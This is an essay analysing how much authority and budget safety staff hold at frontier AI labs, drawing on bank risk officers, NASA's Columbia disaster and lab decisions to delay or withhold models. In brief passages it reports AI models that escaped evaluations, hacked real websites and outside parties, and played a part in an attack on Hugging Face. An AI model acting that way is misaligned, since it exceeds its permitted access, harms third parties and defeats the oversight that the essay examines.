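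There is some evidence that labs miss safety incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the company's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Nobody could have used a veto, however strong, in response to those incidents at the time, because nobody knew about them.

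A veto holder also needs good tests to avoid stopping safe models. A hypothetical lab plans 20 releases a year, two of them dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models but also flag 20% of the safe ones. An officer who blocked every flagged model would block about five a year, and more than two-thirds of those would be safe. Others at the company would soon want to overrule the officer. If better tests flagged only 5% of the safe models, false alarms would fall from 3.6 a year to 0.9. Spending money on testing can therefore make the veto easier to use.

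Resources can also bring influence. A large safety team can place members on product teams, where they hear about problems early and can argue for a fix before a launch date is set. But influence over the budget depends on rank. The Superalignment team asked for more chips, and the senior managers who controlled the compute refused. A low safety share may therefore result from weak authority, and raising the share by law wouldn't give the team power over launches.

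Formal power can also fail against people who control things the company needs. OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it fired Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board can therefore be unable to sustain a decision it has a clear legal right to make. The episode didn't directly test a safety veto, because the board hadn't accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model.

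### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews a model's tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and may accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the decision.

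The board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch more directly. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to preserve the committee's authority, so the company would find it hard to take away. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

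Kolter wouldn't tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never had, that would be weak evidence against the committee after only a few launches. If one launch in ten deserved a delay, there would be a 28% chance that none of the first 12 did. After 40 launches, the chance would be about 1.5%, and a committee that had never intervened would look like a formality, although managers might have fixed problems beforehand because they expected it to object. Publishing the number of launches the committee had changed or delayed would help outsiders tell the difference without revealing trade secrets.

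The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's safety staff could therefore lose an argument because of another company's decision, even though their own model was no safer than before.

In 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was due to leave at the end of July. Chen told employees that the demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles.

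Chen also said that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web. That is reasonable, because problems are easier to fix in training than just before a launch, and a separate team may hear about them too late. But the person who settles disputes between safety and research is now also responsible for research. The merger seems to have given safety staff better access to information and perhaps more influence, but removed their separate reporting line. It will also make safety's share of OpenAI's resources harder to measure, because the same managers now run both kinds of work.

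Whoever controls a team's reporting line can also dissolve the team. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when Leike resigned, and its AGI Readiness team that October. A team that management can dissolve at any time has little protection when it opposes a launch, even if all its members find other jobs in the company.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. Having a named safety officer makes it clear who is accountable. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the officer was also one of the people most responsible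 for building its models.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board, which gives them indirect and slow influence over launches. Trustees who objected to a model could appoint new directors, who could replace the chief executive, but the model might have been in use for months by then. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

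The trust can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one for the next report. A review would disrupt the company much less than a delayed launch, so the trustees' decision not to ask for one raises some doubt about how readily they would use stronger powers. However, they may have decided against a review because they trusted the company's own work.

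Google DeepMind relies on internal councils run by company leaders. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a warning level needs a response plan reviewed and approved by bodies "such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a compliance council at Google. The phrase "such as" leaves some doubt about which council has to approve the plan. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of models. This closed a gap, because power over public releases alone can't prevent a model from doing damage inside the lab.

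Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. A model that obeys a shutdown order is valuable, but a safety officer would still need authority from the company to give the order.

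### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A company can also overrule its safety staff by rewriting the policy they rely on, even if the staff, tests and budget stay the same. Suppose a policy requires a model with a certain ability to wait for stronger safeguards. The staff who measure that ability have a good deal of power, because their result triggers the delay. If the company changes the policy so that executives only have to weigh the risk, the same result becomes one consideration among several.

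Labs have given themselves more discretion over whether to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that by that summer Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

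Several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of strong action on AI risk, so a panel more sympathetic to the labs might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Labs can have good reasons for changing these policies. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a lab that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

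Mowshowitz no longer reads the labs' thresholds literally. If a model crossed one but seemed harmless, he expects the lab would change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't technically crossed one, he expects the lab would act as though it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release. But he wants it to be much harder to loosen a rule when the rule is holding up a launch, even if this sometimes delays a release unnecessarily.

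A lab could answer part of this objection by applying looser rules only to models whose training starts after the change. Executives could still correct a bad threshold, but doing so wouldn't help them launch a model that was already trained or in training.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff are less likely to report a problem if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they wrote to the company's safety oversight groups about their dismissals. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the case would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

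OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had fired them for a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

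Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI investigated and judged the case itself and gave the public few specifics. A lab does need to protect secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But a rule against firing people for raising safety concerns gives little protection if the employer alone decides whether that was the reason. An independent body could examine the evidence in private and report only whether it supported the dismissals.

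The dispute also affects the quality of outside checks. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less than the rules allow, so an evaluator with permission to ask questions would still get poorer answers. The board's committee could then learn less about what the safety staff know, even if the number of safety staff stayed the same.

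### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In October 2026 he announced in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he had quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as one about the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

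A safety staffer who quit OpenAI called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His complaint is mainly about pace. A larger safety budget wouldn't help much if the launch date left no time to use it, and a committee with veto power might not use it if all its members thought that problems could wait until after the launch.

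Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI has argued instead that AI develops through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

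OpenAI and Robinson disagree about how bad the next failure is likely to be. If it will be small and easy to repair, the lab can learn more from releasing the model than from another month of testing, but if it could be very large, learning that way is too dangerous. OpenAI's view favors a veto, where the lab releases a model unless someone shows a good reason to wait, while Robinson's favors a required sign-off, where the people who want to launch must first show that the model is safe.

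Robinson wants labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. These layers are useful only if they are independent. If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous models, only one dangerous model in a thousand gets past all three. But if an executive can overrule all the checks at once, and does so for 5% of dangerous models, at least one in 20 is released. Adding a fourth check would raise safety's share of resources but barely reduce the number of dangerous models released.

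OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures could reduce the damage from the kind of failure Robinson described, but they don't address his claim that the company moves too fast to be careful. Days before his essay, though, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model that failed its safety tests. That decision shows that someone at OpenAI could stop a model, but not whether safety staff could have done so against the chief executive's wishes.

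### Yoshua Bengio on leaving

Yoshua Bengio goes further than Robinson. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the labs' safety efforts aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He says this is partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of getting the next model ready to ship.

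His earlier appeals were mostly about resources. He co-wrote the *Science* paper that asked for a third of research budgets, and TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI* reports that before the Paris AI summit he wanted companies to invest as much in safety research as in improving performance. The letter also says that the labs have made safety research a lower priority. But he thinks researchers could do more good elsewhere, and he doesn't ask them to stay and demand a bigger budget or a veto.

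Bengio doubts that even the chief executives use the power they have. He acknowledges that shareholders, profits and competition constrain them. He says Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council, but he thinks they don't act as if they believe they have a choice. If he is right, moving a veto from a chief executive to a safety officer might achieve less than its supporters hope, because the officer would face the same rivals and investors.

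The argument for leaving is strongest for researchers whose findings the lab ignores. If their work doesn't change what the lab releases, the public loses little when they go. Researchers who can delay a launch, or whom the chief executive listens to, would give up valuable influence, and their replacements might object less often. Bengio has an interest in whether researchers leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He says LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

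Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for a related reason. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue.

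Benton, who was about to join METR, proposes independent assessment. He wants companies to disclose more about how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check whether they meet minimum safety standards. Outside evaluators don't depend on a lab's managers for promotion, so they have some of the independence that safety staff lack. But METR has no power to stop a release. Unless a government gives evaluators that power, they can only inform the people who have it and make a bad decision harder to hide.

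## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and corporate law on authority and budgets

Nobody has tested whether giving safety staff more authority makes an AI lab's models less dangerous, and there may be too few frontier labs to test it. Banks are easier to study because there are hundreds of them and their share prices show how badly they do in a crisis. Their traders also face a temptation much like that of a lab in a hurry, because a risky position can earn them bonuses for years before it causes a large loss.

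### Powerful risk officers and bank losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together the 72 held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings to find out:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer, someone in charge of risk across the whole business;
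- whether this person was an executive officer;
- whether this person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six answers into a risk management index, with weights set by a statistical method based on how the answers vary together. The main index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, but they got similar results with a version that includes whether the officer reports to the board.

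They measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. This fall averaged 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was 5.4% lower when comparing different companies and 13.2% lower when comparing the same company over time. The average fall on a bad day would therefore shrink from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a useful but modest improvement.

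This link could exist even if risk officers never restrained anyone, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution, but doesn't rule out a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and the link with tail risk remained. This test isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size have other things in common, including how closely regulators watch them. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole link.

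Some of their own results suggest that a bank's culture matters a lot. The banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. A lab that has had a serious accident might not give its safety staff more power either.

The study provides little evidence about which powers matter most. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's committee, neither was significantly linked to tail risk within the same bank over time. They also didn't measure the risk department's staff or budget, so their results can't show whether authority matters more than money.

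### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined how reporting lines related to shareholder returns at 85 large US banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in this group lost 26%. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line.

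That difference is enormous, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of seven, one bank that did 70 points better than the rest would raise the average by ten points. It also seems implausible that having a risk officer report to the chief executive would do so much more harm than having neither arrangement. Those six banks probably differed from the others in ways the study didn't measure. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they had no valid instrument (an outside source of variation) to rule it out.

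Aebi and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns unless the committee met about seven times a year or more. Both results suggest that outsiders can learn little from a title or a committee without some evidence of how the bank uses it. However, returns to shareholders aren't the same as safety. Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's returns in normal years, and a lab's investors could object to a powerful safety officer for the same reason.

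### When the law required a risk officer

The best causal evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. If the new committees and officers worked, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add them. The paper also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold.

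*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports their later results, which run to 2018. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, varying the measures and comparisons. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, about what chance alone would produce, and rose significantly in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. Because all 120 versions used overlapping data, the 14% is only weak evidence that risk officers make banks riskier, but the results don't support the idea that requiring one makes a bank safer.

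This contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli less directly than it seems to, because they measured how powerful the risk officer was, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the bank had one at all. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires one may give the officer no real power. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted some executives with other titles, such as chief credit officer, as risk officers. By their definition, every bank in the sample had a risk officer by 2008, before the law existed.

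Other studies disagree too. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a risk officer. Pernell and her co-authors blamed "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Hines and Peters concluded that risk committees set up voluntarily by financial companies were largely symbolic. By contrast, *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, links better performance to formal board practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

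A law that only required every AI lab to appoint a safety officer might therefore achieve very little. The case for giving the officer real power is stronger, but it depends mostly on correlations.

### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had decided before any analysis began that the damage was a maintenance problem, and they didn't authorize the pictures.

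NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the shuttle program's safety staff didn't speak up. They lacked the resources to do detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either approve the program's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. The authority to stop a launch is hard to use without the resources to show why it should be stopped.

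The safety staff also depended for their livelihoods on the shuttle program they were supposed to check. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centers, so the program's budget affected how much safety work it got. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA's headquarters in safety matters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

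After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission had already asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programs. NASA created the office, but didn't give its head direct authority and left most safety work dependent on other programs' money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended funding the safety offices centrally. NASA still hadn't done so when Columbia was lost.

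The amount of money also mattered. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found chronic understaffing and reported that NASA had cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The journalist Graham Warwick cites the board's finding that NASA's shuttle budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s. The safety staff had too little authority and too little money, so Columbia is weak evidence that only authority matters.

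The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. As board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for costs or schedules. It also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

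The investigators based this advice partly on organizations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and the Navy kept technical and funding authority for safety separate from the managers responsible for costs and schedules. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, employed about 3,200 people and had its own laboratories. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

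These comparisons are suggestive, but the investigators chose organizations that had done well and didn't look for independent safety offices that had failed. Air Force and commercial rockets also differ in many ways besides who checks them. The shuttle's later record is inconclusive too. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but even at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would have had a 68% chance of doing so.

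### How US prosecutors judge a compliance program

When a company breaks the law, US Justice Department prosecutors assess a similar internal check, its compliance program, which is the company's system for preventing and detecting misconduct by its own people. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, updated in September 2024, guides them in deciding whether to charge the company, how large a fine to seek and whether to require an outside monitor. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether it is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", and whether it works in practice.

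Under the question about resources and power, the guidance suggests more specific ones:

| Resources | Power |
|---|---|
| Does the compliance team have enough staff and money to do its work? | How do its rank, pay and access to decision-makers compare with those of other departments? |
| Has management refused its requests for resources, and why? | Does it report directly to the board or a board committee? |
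| Can it get the data it needs? | Are senior managers present when it meets directors? |
| How do its resources and technology compare with those the company uses to make money? | Has the company stopped or changed deals because of its concerns? |

In 2024 the department added a question comparing a company's compliance resources with those it uses to make money, which is close to asking for a safety share. But the guidance sets no minimum percentage and rules out a rigid formula, since a suitable program depends on the company's size, industry and risks. A low share would lead prosecutors to ask further questions but would not decide the outcome by itself.

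The questions about past decisions would be especially useful for judging AI labs. If OpenAI were asked about refused requests, for example, an honest answer would have to include the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

The Justice Department's questions show what prosecutors think a serious compliance program looks like, but they aren't evidence that well-funded and powerful compliance teams prevent misconduct. Prosecutors mostly see companies where something has already gone wrong. The questions also concern illegal conduct, and a lab could release a very dangerous model without breaking the law.

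### How far these cases apply to AI labs

In AI labs, as in banks and NASA, the people who gain from moving quickly also have power over those who might tell them to wait. NASA's experience suggests that outsiders should ask who controls a lab's safety budget as well as how large it is. If the head of research can cut a safety team's compute next quarter, the team may hesitate to oppose a launch that the head of research wants. A smaller budget that only the board could change might give the team more independence.

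The power to grant waivers also has a close equivalent at AI labs. NASA's engineers had written requirements, and the investigators wanted someone outside the shuttle program to decide on exceptions. A lab could similarly require independent approval before anyone relaxed a safety threshold. But the Navy's requirements were clear and achievable, while AI researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a very capable model is safe. An independent safety officer at a lab would therefore have more discretion, with fewer agreed standards to guide it.

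The biggest difference is in how much evidence there is. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 banks over 16 years, and every bank had some bad trading days each year. There are only a few frontier labs, and the catastrophes that worry people most have never happened. A common rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years therefore point to a risk below about 1 in 1,800 a year. A lab with 40 launches and no catastrophe could rule out only a risk above roughly 7% per launch, and even that assumes its next model is no more dangerous than its earlier ones.

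Labs could learn from smaller failures, which are more common. NASA had this kind of evidence too, since foam had struck shuttles over 22 years of flights, but managers took each safe return as a sign that the strikes weren't dangerous. A lab whose agents escape from a test without doing much damage could make the same mistake, especially if the people who interpret the incident are also responsible for the lab's next launch.

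## Delays, pauses and withheld models as evidence of commitment

Outsiders can look at what a lab has given up for evidence of how careful it is, since they can't learn this by counting catastrophes. Costly restraint is a decision to delay, withhold or forgo something even though the lab loses sales, part of its lead over rivals, or something else of real value. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had made such decisions.

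### When giving something up is evidence

Any lab can say that it puts safety first, because the words cost a careless lab no more than a careful one. A delay is better evidence if a lab that cared only about profit would have refused to make it. That is true when

commercial benefit of the delay < sales lost < commercial benefit + value the lab puts on the risk removed

Suppose a delay would lose a lab $300 million in sales but earn it $50 million through good publicity. A lab that cared only about profit would release the model on time, while one that also valued the reduction in risk at $400 million would wait. If the publicity were worth $350 million, both would wait, and outsiders could not tell the two labs apart by the delay.

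The same point applies when outsiders are unsure how other labs would behave. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a lab cares about safety, and that 80% of labs that care would delay in its position. If only 10% of labs that don't care would delay, a delay should raise the outsiders' estimate to 89%. If 70% would, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

A lack of compute can make a delay cheap. If all of a lab's chips are already busy serving an older model, withholding the new one costs only the extra profit it would have earned on the same chips. Even an expensive delay can be weak evidence of the lab's priorities if a government or a security breach forced it.

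### What restraint does to the safety share

When a lab holds back, safety's share of its research compute can rise or fall without any change in its safety work. In the first of Dean and Larsen's imaginary allocations, capabilities research gets 64% of a lab's compute and safety research at most 4%. The other rows below are variations on it:

| What the lab does | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Safety's share of research compute |
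|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64 | 4 | 19 | 5.9% |
| Cuts capabilities research and serves more customers | 20 | 4 | 63 | 16.7% |
| Withholds a model from customers and uses the spare chips for capabilities research | 74 | 4 | 9 | 5.1% |

In the second row, safety's share of research compute nearly triples, although the safety team has no more chips than before. In the third, the share falls even though the lab has given up sales. Safety's share of all compute is 4% throughout, so that figure doesn't reveal either decision.

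The two kinds of restraint also have different effects. The lab in the second row slows its research but may earn more if enough customers want the extra service. The lab in the third row protects the public from one model while working faster on the next.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software.

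The safety reason was good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the program's first weeks, and that people could no longer fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Attackers with the same model would have had many unfixed flaws to exploit.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Amodei counts the delay among Anthropic's commercially costly decisions, and the company presumably lost sales. But the announcement was also a powerful advertisement for its technology, and Anthropic has said that demand for its compute usually exceeds supply, so it might not have been able to serve a popular new model widely anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on June 9, about nine weeks after the announcement.

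Anthropic used the model itself during the delay. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that the company will postpone sales to reduce a specific danger, but not that it will slow its own research.

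### OpenAI's paused training

OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but accounts disagree about when and why. According to Axios, Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause training its models. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August, after security researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's Preparedness Framework. In a November 30 essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

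These could be three pauses or different descriptions of one. Voss's version is the least reliable, since the article gives no source for the pause. It also says that business customers lost access in the middle of tasks, which pausing a training run wouldn't normally cause. Altman and Brockman were in a position to know that a pause took place, but they also had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, because they were asking other labs to accept limits.

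The reason for the pause affects what it shows about OpenAI's priorities. Almost any company would stop work that had just led to a break-in, if only to find out what had happened and limit its legal liability. If a dangerous test result triggered the pause, as Voss reports, the pause is better evidence of commitment, because OpenAI would have been following its own safety policy when it could have tried to explain the result away.

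To estimate what the pause cost, outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and how OpenAI used the chips in the meantime. Suppose the run used 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost $9.6 million a day, or $288 million over 30 days. If OpenAI quickly moved them to customers or other experiments, it would lose much less money, though a month's delay could still matter to a company in a close race. OpenAI could publish these figures without revealing how it trains its models.

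### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can keep a model from the public and still use it for its own work. It then gives up the revenue from selling the model, but its researchers get an advantage that its competitors can't buy.

Keeping a model inside the lab doesn't make it safe, because it can still do damage elsewhere during testing, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Internal use is also hard for outsiders to follow. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a lab can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public still thinks the previous generation is the newest. For a withheld model, it would be useful to know when most employees got access and whether the lab has limited what they can use it for. A lab that stopped using its best model for capabilities research would be giving up much more than one that only kept it off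 the market.

### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin listed nine Anthropic actions that he thought conflicted with its concern about safety. Amodei replied with a list of safety decisions from the same year that he said had been very costly commercially, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply and summarizes both lists.

Several of Amodei's examples involve restraint or political risk. The last column below gives a possible commercial motive for each, which is a guess:

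| Anthropic's choice | What it gave up | How it might also have benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying Mythos | Early sales | Publicity for the model |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Some legitimate use that the filters block | Less legal liability |
| Refusing certain military uses | Government business | Loyalty from staff and customers |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Sales | Less chance that rivals there copy its models |
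| Supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law | Political goodwill | Similar duties for its competitors |

Amodei's list also includes supporting export controls, publishing long safety reports and an essay on AI policy, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, and he accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making them. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

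Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest case to explain as a way to make money. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, according to Voss. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026, but Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that outcome when it refused, and a second case was still pending in September. The refusal is strong evidence that the company is willing to lose business over some principles, though it concerns what customers may do with a model rather than how fast Anthropic builds the next one.

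Calvin's criticisms were mostly about speed and rules. He objected to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute, its chip design team, and its heavy use of compute and AI to accelerate its research. He also objected to the end of its promise to pause unilaterally, and to a new compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models. Other criticisms were about politics, such as a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

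Amodei replied that the compute deals, the chip team and the faster research were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the looser rules as necessary flexibility, but agreed that the company could have better handled the bill, the letter and a remark about safety from "second place".

Counting the items on each list wouldn't settle much, because each man chose his own examples. The lists are also compatible. Amodei's shows that Anthropic has lost sales and faced political trouble for the sake of safety, but it includes no decision to slow capabilities research, which is what worries Calvin most. Lost sales might slow research by leaving less money for chips, but Anthropic's compute spending kept growing about fourfold a year.

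### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the essay's proposal that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the regulators who work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

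According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a halt by one company would merely change who was ahead. This may be true, and employees of frontier labs make a similar argument about competition in their open letter. But a conditional offer requires no sacrifice until rivals accept it, so an insincere lab could make the same offer if it expected them to refuse.

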